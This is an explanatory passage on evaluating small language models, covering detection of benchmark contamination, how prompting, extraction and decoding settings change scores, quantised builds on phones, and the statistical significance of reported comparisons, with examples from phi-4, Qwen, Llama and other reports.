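An outsider can also look for direct signs that a model has memorized test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the beginning of questions from MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, and from newer tests, and checked whether they could complete them word for word. In one example, the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which is about perfect powers, and solved it, while Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

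The table gives the share of questions that two models completed exactly. AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench both appeared after the models' release.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 60% of the question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 65.8% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% |
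| LiveMathBench | 0% | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

When given only 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 2% and Llama 1% in the same test. These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trained on MATH-500.

The test needs a control, as the results for longer prompts show. Neither model could have memorised AIME 2025, yet both completed some of its questions word for word when only the last fifth was missing. Competition questions often end in a standard way, so a model can guess a short ending. A tester should therefore cut the question early and run the same test on questions the model cannot have seen.

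This finding helped to explain why other researchers had seen reinforcement learning improve Qwen2.5's mathematics scores even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards reliably improved its scores on these problems, but random rewards did not. The earlier gains from random rewards had probably come from drawing out memorised answers.

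Completion rates don't show how many points a score is inflated by, though. A low rate also doesn't rule out contamination, because a model trained on paraphrases of the test questions may never have learned their exact wording.

Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to the test text. One of them, CoDeC, measures how well a model predicts a benchmark question, then measures it again after showing the model another question from the same benchmark. The extra example usually improves the prediction if the benchmark is unfamiliar. If it often makes the prediction worse, the model may have trained on the benchmark.

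*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on models whose training data was at least partly known. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. In one trial on four models from the Pythia family, whose training data is public, CoDeC labelled all the text as training data, including similar text the models had not trained on.

The best method in that trial was dataset inference, which was right in 28 of 32 cases. It compares the suspect questions with a second set that the model has never seen. The two sets must be very similar, or the method can wrongly flag an ordinary difference between them as a leak. An outsider checking a public benchmark seldom has such a second set. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for claiming that a score is clean.

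Detection is harder still for models that write out long reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues, who measured how much leaked questions could raise scores by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, also tested ten detection methods on contaminated models. Several methods could identify the leaked questions at first, but they became less accurate after further training on clean problems, even though most of the inflation remained. When the leak came at the end of training, nearly all the methods did little better than guessing, including one that asks a model to complete a question. The contaminated models had also become more confident about similar unseen questions, so high confidence no longer distinguished the leaked ones.

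For a recent small model, a high completion rate is good evidence of a leak, but a clean result from any of these methods is very weak evidence that there was none. Rebuilt tests avoid this weakness because further training may hide the signs of memorisation, but it doesn't supply the answers to new questions.

### Testing on fresh questions

Proving that a model has never seen a benchmark is difficult. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) argues that such proof would require test material that postdates the training data's cutoff or is provably absent from the data. The phi-4 report includes a test that meets the first condition.

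In November 2024, after Microsoft had collected all of phi-4's training data, American students took the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two multiple-choice mathematics competitions. Abdin and colleagues ran phi-4 and other models on all four tests, which contain 78 different questions. Phi-4 averaged more than 89 points out of 150, ahead of several much larger models.

The team took some care to keep the result independent of development. They chose the final model from three candidates before measuring its AMC score, although they had already seen the scores of the other two. All three averaged above 89, so the choice could not have made much difference.

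The AMC result makes it very unlikely that phi-4's high MATH score came mainly from memorised answers. If it had, phi-4 should have fallen behind the larger models on new questions. But the result doesn't rule out a few points of inflation on MATH. The two tests differ in difficulty and scoring, so the difference between phi-4's scores on them doesn't measure inflation.

The AMC questions were new to phi-4, but their style was familiar. The MATH benchmark draws on earlier AMC papers, and phi-4 had trained on a very large number of mathematics problems. Someone who wants a model for competition problems can accept the AMC score as reported, but it is weaker evidence of ability in other kinds of mathematics.

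The test is also small, with 78 questions. The main text says that the scores average 100 runs, while the appendix mentions 10 answers to each question. Either way, repeating the questions reduces the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't make the questions more representative. Microsoft's later *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) makes a similar point about AIME, another small competition. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini did very well on it but less well on a broader set of problems, where they were weak in discrete mathematics and geometry.

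A mathematics competition also provides no evidence about leaks in tests of other subjects. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has been public since November 2023, a year before phi-4's AMC test, though Abdin and colleagues describe it as contamination-proof because its questions were original and not on the web. The team did filter the training data for GPQA questions, but used the word-matching method that misses paraphrases.

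The report's other source of unpublished questions is PhiBench, an internal Microsoft benchmark whose questions the phi-4 team wrote. Phi-4 ranks much lower on it than on MATH.

| Model | MATH | PhiBench |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (14B) | 80.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 75.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.3 | 57.1 |
| phi-3 (14B) | 44.6 | 43.9 |

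Phi-4 ranks first of the seven models on MATH, 5.8 points ahead of GPT-4o, but fifth on PhiBench, 16.2 points behind it. Leaked test questions could explain this pattern, but so could the different skills the two benchmarks test. PhiBench includes debugging and explaining code, finding errors in proofs and writing related problems, and a model that excels at competition mathematics could be mediocre at those tasks. The AMC result also counts against a leak as the main explanation.

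Abdin and colleagues used PhiBench, a private test, to choose phi-4's data mixtures and training settings, which should have helped phi-4 more than its rivals. Even so, phi-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4o, a deficit that is more informative given phi-4's likely advantage. Its wins over GPT-4o on MATH and GPQA are therefore a poor guide to how the two models compare on broader work.

New questions can also produce a misleading score if the test has other faults. A low score on them is evidence that a model's other scores are inflated only if the new test measures ability. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) reports results on questions generated from recent scientific papers. On one set of computer science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 31.3% and the much larger Qwen3-32B scored 3.2%. In the Phi family, Phi-2 scored 23.7%, Phi-3-mini 11.9% and Phi-3.5-mini 4.0%. It is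 more likely that some of these models didn't answer in the expected format than that the larger or newer ones were less able.

### Correcting a contaminated score

Writing new tests is expensive, so some researchers try to correct scores on existing tests instead. They change how the model generates answers to suppress memorised ones. To check whether this works, they deliberately contaminate a model, apply the correction and compare its score with that of a clean version. Matching scores suggest that the correction worked.

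Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that this check can be badly wrong. They asked each model every question 50 times to estimate its chance of answering correctly. The check averages the difference between the corrected model's chance and the clean model's over all questions, so positive and negative errors cancel out. If a correction makes the chance 20 percentage points too high on half the questions and 20 points too low on the other half, the average difference is zero, although every question is off by 20 points. Averaging the absolute differences avoids this.

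When a method corrects a score for contamination, its errors on individual questions can largely cancel out in the average. Researchers contaminated Llama 2 7B with GSM8K test questions, which raised its average chance of a correct answer by 32 points. One existing correction method reduced that gap to 2 points, but its average error per question was still 19 points, because it left much of the inflation in place on some questions and suppressed real ability on others.

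Hou and colleagues also contaminated the base version of Gemma 4 E2B. They used a stricter average here, giving equal weight to questions that the clean model finds easy and questions that it finds hard. Without any correction, the error was 31 points. The method that had looked almost perfect on Llama 2 reduced it only to 30.6 points, and the best method, which was their own, reduced it to 23. When the leaked questions were paraphrases, the first of these methods raised the error from 22 points to 27. Because the researchers added the leak themselves, these results are not evidence that Google DeepMind's released model is contaminated. They do mean that nobody can yet reliably work out the clean score from a suspect one for a model like this.

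Inflation can also go unnoticed if the rebuilt test is easier than the original. GSM1k, a rebuilt version of GSM8K, may be slightly easier, since people solved a few more of its problems in the same time and some Claude models scored higher on it. If so, a model with equal scores on the two tests could still have a slightly inflated GSM8K score.

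## How much does the evaluation protocol change a small model's score?

Two testers can give the same model the same uncontaminated questions and still report very different scores. The difference comes from how they prompt the model, generate its replies and mark them.

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured many of these effects by changing one part of the protocol at a time. They ran 10 models, from 8-billion-parameter ones to GPT-5.4, on 48,662 questions from eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They tested only cybersecurity, so the effects may differ in size for other subjects.

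### From the question file to the reply

In an invented example, the file contains the question "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere?", the options A) oxygen, B) carbon dioxide, C) nitrogen and D) argon, and the correct answer, C.

Even the order of the answer options can change a model's score. Manik and Wang prepared 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, for *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) and found that the correct answer was always A. A model that always chose A would have scored 100% before they shuffled the options and 23.8% afterward.

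The software then builds a prompt, often with worked examples before the question, but these don't help every model. On 238 GSM8K questions, Manik and Wang found that Gemma 4 26B-A4B got 79.4% right without examples and 68.1% with them. Qwen3-8B with examples got the best score on those questions, 81.9%.

A small flaw in a prompt's wording can keep a model from giving a valid answer. The prompt for the CyberMetric benchmark showed the answer format with a placeholder in it. Four of the ten models in the cybersecurity audit copied the placeholder, continued the instructions or returned almost nothing. All four gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder.

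For an instruct model, the evaluation harness should also wrap the prompt in the model's chat template, but some harnesses leave the template out by default. *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (Cao, Gang and Veluri, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Hermes-3 on predicting whether a share price would rise or fall. The model was right 54.1% of the time without the template and 57.9% with it.

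Scores also depend on whether the software compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options or reads a written reply. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 36 instruct models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The models averaged 39.9% on MMLU when the software compared probabilities and 62.0% when they wrote replies. Reasoning before answering explains little of that gap, because the models averaged 59.4% even when the prompt asked for the answer alone. Reasoning matters much more in mathematics, where the GSM8K average was 43.1% when the prompt asked for the answer alone and 73.6% when it allowed reasoning.

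Comparing probabilities can give a higher or lower score than grading written replies. On RedSage-Bench, Berriche and colleagues found that the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 86.6% by probabilities and 45.7% by written replies, while Qwen3.6-35B scored 59.2% by probabilities and 85.9% by written replies. The scoring method therefore determines which model looks better.

If the model writes a reply, the tester has to choose a temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. The CyberMetric paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released code effectively uses zero. Scores for Primus-Merged, an 8-billion-parameter cybersecurity model, differed by 40 points between the two settings, largely because temperature affected how often the model followed the answer format.

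The tester also decides when a reply must end. The SecEval benchmark allows only five tokens, but the service that hosts GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because the software counted stray letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. RedSage-Bench ends a reply at the first line break, and Qwen3.6-35B produced one during its reasoning, before it had given an answer. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points. A limit that cuts off one reply in ten would be much harder to notice than one that produces a score near zero.

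### How the same reply can be right and wrong

Suppose the model answers the question about the atmosphere with "C. Nitrogen makes up about 78% of the atmosphere, while oxygen makes up about 21%." A person would mark this correct, but software might not.

| Extraction rule | What the software finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply must be "C" | No match | Wrong |
| The reply must begin with "C" | C | Right |
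| Take the option name that comes first in the reply | Nitrogen | Right |
| Go down the list of options and take the first one that appears anywhere in the reply | Oxygen | Wrong |
| Take the letter after "Answer:" on the last line | No match | Wrong |

All of these rules resemble ones in use. RedSage-Bench, for example, reports one score that counts only replies matching the answer exactly and another that counts any reply beginning with the answer. On the same replies, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% by the first rule and 80.0% by the second.

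The two rules that search for option names caused a similar problem in FLARE, a set of financial tests. FLARE's own code checks the options in their listed order and takes the first one it finds anywhere in the reply, while the general-purpose harness it derives from takes the option that appears earliest in the reply. Cao and colleagues applied both rules to identical replies from open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and accuracy differed by up to 42 points.

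In Financial PhraseBank, one of the FLARE tests, models classify a piece of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Always giving the most common answer would score 59.5%. Four of the seven models scored below 59.5% under FLARE's rule but above it under the other rule. EuroLLM-9B, for example, scored 37.1% under FLARE's rule and 62.3% under the other. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.4% under both, because none of its replies named more than one option.

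Models often name several options because they restate the question. In the share-price test, one model began its reply by stating that it would determine whether the price "will rise or fall". FLARE's software recorded this as a prediction that the price would rise.

Stricter matching can fail too. In Headlines, a set of yes-or-no questions about financial news, FLARE counts a reply as "Yes" only if it contains nothing else. One model correctly wrote "Yes", left some blank lines and wrote "Yes" again, and FLARE recorded "No". A model that never gives a bare "Yes" gets 0.5995 on the benchmark's main metric, and nine of the 34 published scores are exactly that number. Cao and colleagues reran five of those nine models, and none gave a bare "Yes" to any of the 20,547 questions. Those five models' published scores are therefore almost no evidence of how well they understand financial news.

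The tester must also decide what to do with replies that the software can't read. On one cybersecurity task, the software could read only two of Gemma 4 31B's 1,000 replies, and both were correct. The benchmark ignores unreadable replies, so the model scored 100%. It would have scored 0.2% if unreadable replies counted as wrong.

These are extreme cases. In Berriche and colleagues' audit, the choice of extraction rule affected eight models' scores, with a median difference of 1.3 points. Eight models scored differently by probabilities than by written replies, with a median difference of 2.8 points. Differences of that size wouldn't change a general impression of a model, but they could change which of two closely matched models scores higher.

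Several small differences can also add up. When Berriche and colleagues applied the same settings to ten models, as far as each benchmark allowed, nine moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. An outsider would have trouble recreating even the original rankings, because 44 of the 72 settings the team examined were not documented well enough to reproduce.

### Llama 3.3 in the phi-4 report

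The same model can score differently under two evaluation protocols. In the phi-4 report's main results table, Llama-3.3-70B scores 66.3 on MATH and 78.9 on HumanEval, while Meta, Llama's developer, reported 77 and 88. The phi-4 report discloses the difference in a footnote and suggests that the simple-evals framework "has a strict formatting requirement" that Llama models have particular difficulty meeting.

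How phi-4 compares with Llama depends on which Llama scores are used. On MATH, phi-4 scores 80.4, which is 14.1 points above Llama's score in the table but only 3.4 above Meta's figure. On HumanEval, it scores 82.6, which is 3.7 points above Llama's score in the table but 5.4 below Meta's figure. Neither comparison is clearly the right one, since phi-4 might also have scored differently under Meta's protocol.

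Abdin and colleagues don't test their explanation, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues provide some independent support for it. They asked models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and the answer. On free-response mathematics, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model broke this format more than 60% of the time. The marking software scored it 30.4 points too low, and answers the software couldn't read accounted for 29.0 of those points. For the 8-billion-parameter version, such answers accounted for only 0.8 points.

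Llama 3.3 generally follows instructions well. It scores 89.3 on IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, compared with 63.0 for phi-4. This is the highest IFEval score in phi-4's table. The gap in mathematics is therefore more likely to arise because Llama has learned to present answers in a form that simple-evals doesn't recognise than because it follows instructions poorly. That wouldn't necessarily explain the HumanEval gap, because HumanEval tests code.

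### Does format matter more for small models?

A model has to present its answer in the required format as well as solve the problem, and small models tend to be worse at following instructions. They may also repeat the same text without ever reaching an answer. If so, a strict protocol would understate small models' ability more than large models'.

Some measurements suggest that the evaluation protocol affects smaller models' scores more. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked Llama 3 models to find answers in a passage, unreadable replies lowered the 1-billion-parameter version's score by 18.1 points, the 8-billion-parameter version's by 4.0 and the 70-billion-parameter version's by 0.1. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models in the same series were consistently less sensitive to prompt wording. Sensitivity also fell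 substantially when the prompt included one worked example.

*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) examined replies that software couldn't parse when models extracted information from clinical notes. The software found no structured answer in 19.0% of these failures for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, 21.0% for 8-billion-parameter models and 2.4% for 14-billion-parameter models. This usually happened because the model repeated itself endlessly.

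Small models can also be sensitive to details that wouldn't matter to a person. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested two small models on turning requests into structured commands. Changing only the names of the commands' building blocks lowered accuracy by 10.6 points for a Qwen model and 3.2 points for LFM2.

But other results go the opposite way. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites the Llama 2 chat models, whose scores varied slightly more between prompts at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Among models that read images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that the larger Qwen2.5-VL varied less between prompt formats than the smaller one (2.6 points against 7.1), while the larger Gemma 3 varied more (5.9 against 3.9). *SyPS* (2026), which measures how social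 cues in a prompt affect a model's tendency to agree with the user, found wide variation among models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Small models probably break a required format more often than larger ones from the same family, but the family and the task can matter more than size, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama's mathematics results show. So a tester can't assume that a small model's score is too low. Counting the unreadable replies would show how much of the lost score might be due to format.

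### Common protocols and their limits

Differences between scores would be easier to interpret if every developer used the same protocol. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes an open standard that specifies the prompt format, the worked examples, the form of each question and how to compare probabilities.

OLMES allows two forms of multiple-choice question. In the ordinary form, the prompt lists all the options and the model chooses a letter. In the cloze form, the software puts each answer after the question in turn and measures the probability the model assigns to it. For the question about the atmosphere, it would compare the probabilities of "nitrogen", "carbon dioxide" and so on, usually adjusting for length because longer answers tend to be less probable. Small base models need the cloze form because they handle lettered options badly, while larger ones can use the ordinary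 form.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report for the open OLMo 2 models, applies this standard. The developers ran both forms for every base model they compared and kept the better score. This is a reasonable compromise because every model is tested the same way and none is judged on a form that doesn't suit it.

Better marking software can also reduce the effect of format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter classifier to label replies right or wrong, given the question and the correct answer. On MATH, its labels matched the reference labels 93.7% of the time, compared with 73.3% for software that searches for a set pattern. The reference labels came from a larger language model, which agreed with human markers on 97.5% of a sample.

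The main argument against a uniform protocol is that it can put a model at a disadvantage if it was trained to answer differently. Manik and Wang gave every model the same prompts and limited each GSM8K answer to 512 tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to write out long reasoning, gave no readable answer to between 95.8% and 98.3% of the questions, depending on the prompt. Its very low score is relevant to someone who needs short answers from that exact setup, but it isn't a useful measure of the model's mathematical ability.

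Evaluators can instead use the settings each developer recommends. Liquid AI partly did this in *LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), its launch post for a small model designed for phones. On two benchmarks, the company ran most models at a temperature of zero but used 0.6 for Qwen models, which tend to get stuck in loops at zero.

Such exceptions give the tester more choices, so scores can differ widely between testers. IFBench, for example, tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word count. Qwen gives Qwen3.5-4B a score of 59.2, while Liquid AI measured 48.4 and Nanbeige, another developer of small models, lists 41.4. Nanbeige's own 3-billion-parameter model scores 54.6, which is 13 points ahead of Qwen3.5-4B by Nanbeige's figures and almost 5 points behind by Qwen's. Both lower scores come from competitors, but that doesn't prove they are unfair. Without the full settings and the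 model's replies, an outsider can't tell which score best reflects its ability.

### Full-precision scores and quantised phones

Developers usually publish scores for a model's full-precision weights, but phones generally run quantised versions. Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* (2026), which presents tools for testing models on devices, notes that the effect of quantisation on quality varies with the model, the format and the task. The version people use may therefore score lower than the published figure.

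*Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports scores for 41 model builds that phones can run, all with weights of 4 bits or fewer. The five tests covered tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, science and mathematics. According to the company's *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*, prompts and replies had to fit within 16,000 tokens, and a reply that ran out of space before giving an answer counted as wrong.

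For three models, there is a developer's score on the same benchmark.

| Model | Benchmark | Developer's score | Score for the 4-bit build |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | IFBench | 59.2 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GPQA Diamond | 81.7 | 79 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | GPQA Diamond | 87.4 | 67 |

The two scores for LFM2.5-2.6B are almost identical, even though Liquid AI used different software and allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens. Quantisation seems to have lowered this model's IFBench score very little. Liquid AI is a partner in the mobile project and ran the speed and memory tests, but Artificial Analysis ran the ability tests. The 4-bit score for Qwen3.5-9B is with thinking mode off, so the small gap may have more than one cause.

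Quantisation is only one possible cause of Nanbeige4.2-3B's 20-point gap on GPQA Diamond, and the token limit is another. Nanbeige recommends allowing up to 131,072 new tokens for reasoning tasks, about eight times Artificial Analysis's original limit. When Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 64,000 tokens, the model's average over the five tests rose from 63 to 65. Even if all of that gain came from GPQA Diamond, the score on that test would have risen by only about 10 points, half of the gap.

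The prompt and other settings may explain some of the rest. On the model's Hugging Face page, a user reported scoring only 70 to 75 on GPQA with settings close to the recommended ones. Nanbeige replied that the user's configuration probably didn't match its own, and gave its exact prompt, sampling settings and 98,304-token limit. So the published score may be correct for that configuration but a poor guide to what other users will get.

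To isolate the effect of quantisation, a tester would have to run the full-precision and quantised weights with the same prompts, limits and software. Liquid AI designed Pipette to compare quantised models with full-precision results where available.

On a phone, a time limit can affect a model's score more than the precision of its weights. Artificial Analysis also calculated scores with each reply limited to what an iPhone 17 Pro could generate in one minute. Nanbeige4.2-3B, which had tied for first place with an average of 63, fell to 18. It generates about 14 tokens a second on that phone, so it had about 850 tokens for each answer and rarely finished its reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B now led with 47. It has more parameters than Nanbeige4.2-3B but uses only a fraction of them for each token, which makes it much faster.

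## Are the comparisons in these reports sound?

Claims about small models are usually comparisons. A score of 69% on MMLU means little to most readers until they learn that GPT-3.5 scored 71%. But a comparison can mislead even when both scores are correct, because the two models may have been tested under different conditions or the gap between their scores may be due to chance.

### Where the other models' scores come from

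A developer can run a rival model itself or copy a score that someone else published. To find out which is more common, Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, randomly sampled 40 technical reports for open-weight models, spread across 2020 to 2026. Two language models from different companies read each report and supported every answer with a quotation. A script checked that the quotations were real, and a third language model settled disagreements.

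Only 8 of the 40 developers reran the rival models under one setup, while 22 copied some or all of the comparison scores. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation. The sample covers models of all sizes, including Phi-3 and the first Gemma but not phi-4 or Gemma 4.

These counts are approximate because no person has checked them. For example, the coders labelled Phi-3's comparisons a mixture of rerun and copied scores, although Microsoft says it ran the models in its main table through one pipeline. The label may refer to other comparisons in the report, or it may be a mistake. Still, the coders agreed on 85% of the reports when judging whether the developer had rerun the tests on rival models, so correcting a few errors would not make rerunning them the usual practice.

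Developers sometimes have to copy a rival model's published score because they have no access to the model. When they can run the model themselves, it may do badly in a format it wasn't trained for. The most useful approach is to rerun the rival and also give the score its developer reported, as the Phi-4 Technical Report does for Llama 3.3.

A developer that copies scores should at least label them. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon report on a much larger model with 106 billion parameters, lists the four models its team tested in one group of columns and six sets of published scores in another. It marks the best result only among the four tested models.

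The same report shows that a copied score can mean little on some tests. In τ²-bench, the model acts as a customer service agent and another language model plays the customer. Chang and colleagues found that changing only the simulated customer moved a score by up to 23.7 points. Gemma 4 E2B has two published scores on the retail part of this test, 29.4 on Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma 4*, and 34.6 in the technical report. A different simulated customer could explain that gap, but so could a new run or another change in the setup.

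Readers often can't check whether two scores came from the same conditions. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 5,079 published results from eight organisations on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Of these, 98% lacked the temperature, the limit on reply length or both. Most of the models had results only from third parties, so poor documentation isn't confined to developers. Where developers and third parties had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may be in papers that the collection software didn't capture.

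Independent confirmation is also rare. In the collection, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one source. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than five points about half the time. On MMLU-Pro, one tester scored Llama 3.2 at 20.9% and another at 61.8%, but the model comes in several sizes and the example is listed without one, so the testers may have used different models.

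### Why one model beats another

A comparison of finished models can't show why one scored higher. If a new model has a different design, more data and longer training than its predecessor, any of these could have raised its score. To isolate one change, a developer has to run an ablation, which means training the model with and without that change and keeping everything else the same.

Türkoğlu found 73 claims of a new architecture or training method in 28 of the 40 reports. Only 19 came with a controlled ablation. Another 20 came with a comparison in which other things changed too, and 34 came with no comparison. The Phi-3 report made no such claims, presumably because Microsoft credited the training data rather than a new architecture.

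A model's success is weak evidence that any one of its ingredients helped, though an untested claim that it did may still be true. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 study by Narang and colleagues that tried many proposed changes to the standard language model design in one shared implementation and found that most didn't help. A 2026 follow-up found the same for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

Outsiders can rarely run the missing ablations themselves. Of the 40 reports, 29 gave the number of training tokens and 12 gave the computing power used. Only two described the data mixture in enough detail to rebuild it, although the coders often disagreed on this. One report, for the open model OLMoE, gave all three.

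### Could the gap be chance?

A test contains only a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of the gap between two models' scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²) if the tester treats the scores as independent. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The table gives the gap needed for significance when both models answer about half the questions correctly in a single run.

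| Test | Questions | Standard error of one score | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 3.6 points | 9.8 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 points | 10.8 points |
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 9.1 points | 25.3 points |

By this standard, phi-3-mini is behind Mixtral on MMLU, because the test is large enough that the 1.7-point gap is about three standard errors. Phi-4's reported 3.7-point lead over Llama 3.3 on HumanEval is much less certain. It amounts to six problems, or less than one standard error if each model ran once.

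A paired comparison can detect smaller gaps because both models answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and model B gets 66. If their results differ on 10 questions, B got 8 of those right and A got 2, so B's lead is about 1.9 standard errors. If their results differ on 40 questions, B got 23 of those right and A got 17, and the same six-point lead is less than one standard error. A results table contains only the totals, so outsiders can't do this calculation unless the developer releases the result for each question.

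Readers who have only the total scores can estimate the paired standard error from the standard error of one model's score. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually about equal. The paired standard error is therefore about 30% smaller than the unpaired one. On HumanEval, pairing reduces the gap needed for statistical significance from 11 points to 8.

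Chance also affects the answers, because a model that samples its replies may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Sida Wang separates this variation from the variation between questions. If a tester runs the whole test K times and averages the scores, then

SE² = (question variance + answer variance/K)/n.

More runs reduce only the variance between runs. Even a hundred runs of AIME would cover only 30 problems, so the variance from the choice of questions would remain. Repetition works best together with pairing, which compares models question by question and often removes much of the question variance. Wang estimates that a tester using both could detect a gap of 2 to 4 points on HumanEval.

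### How much small reasoning models vary

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that starts the random sampling. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and up to 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. The paper calls these figures standard deviations, but they are probably ranges, because the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions can't exceed about 9 points.

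This variation is large enough to produce an apparent improvement. The developers of OpenRS, a set of 1.5-billion-parameter models, reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model ten times on AIME 2024. The base model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The three OpenRS models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, and none was significantly better than the base model.

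DeepScaleR, another model with the same starting point, averaged 37.0%. Its 8.3-point lead is about three standard errors, counting only variation between runs. It also gained 8 points on the following year's AIME, so its improvement is much more credible than those of the OpenRS models.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Even averages of several runs can differ noticeably. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives three eight-run averages for Qwen3-1.7B on each of two mathematics competitions. They were 35.0%, 35.8% and 33.3% on AIME 2026, and 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on the other. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* also warns that two sets of five runs can differ, and that most published comparisons on AIME 2025 used only one run.

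Repeated runs don't capture every source of variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that moving one OpenRS model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds. Prompt wording and the choice of judge model add more uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors published for typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors about 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

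Training results also vary by chance. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had AI agents try to improve a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then repeated the resulting training with three seeds. The standard deviation between the trained models was mostly 1 to 3 points, but reached 6.9 points on coding in one case. Someone choosing between two released models can ignore this variation, because their weights are fixed. It matters when a developer claims that a new training method is better, because one lucky run could produce the same gain. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward in Türkoğlu's sample mentions a second training run. A full rerun may be too expensive, but a developer could at least state that a result comes from one run.

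### Choosing the best result

Developers usually save many checkpoints (versions of a model from different points in training) and release one of them. If they pick the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score and report that score, it will tend to be too high, because luck partly determines which checkpoint scores highest.

If ten checkpoints are equally good and their test scores vary with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as the OpenRS starting model's did on AIME, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations, or 7 points, above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, choosing the highest score would add less than half a point. Rerunning the chosen checkpoint with new seeds would remove most of this error. Testing it on questions not used to choose it would also remove any advantage it gained by happening to suit the original test.

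The choice of benchmarks creates a similar problem. Two equally good models will each lead on about half of 20 tests. A developer that reported only the ten tests its model led on would appear to have the better model, even though every score was correct.

Selective reporting is hard to detect because developers report such different sets of tests. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected developers' scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks and found only 10.3% of the possible scores. They also flagged 38 benchmarks whose published scores came from conflicting protocols. Many scores are missing for innocent reasons, such as when a test didn't exist at the model's release or doesn't suit its purpose, but with so many gaps, a deliberate omission doesn't stand out.

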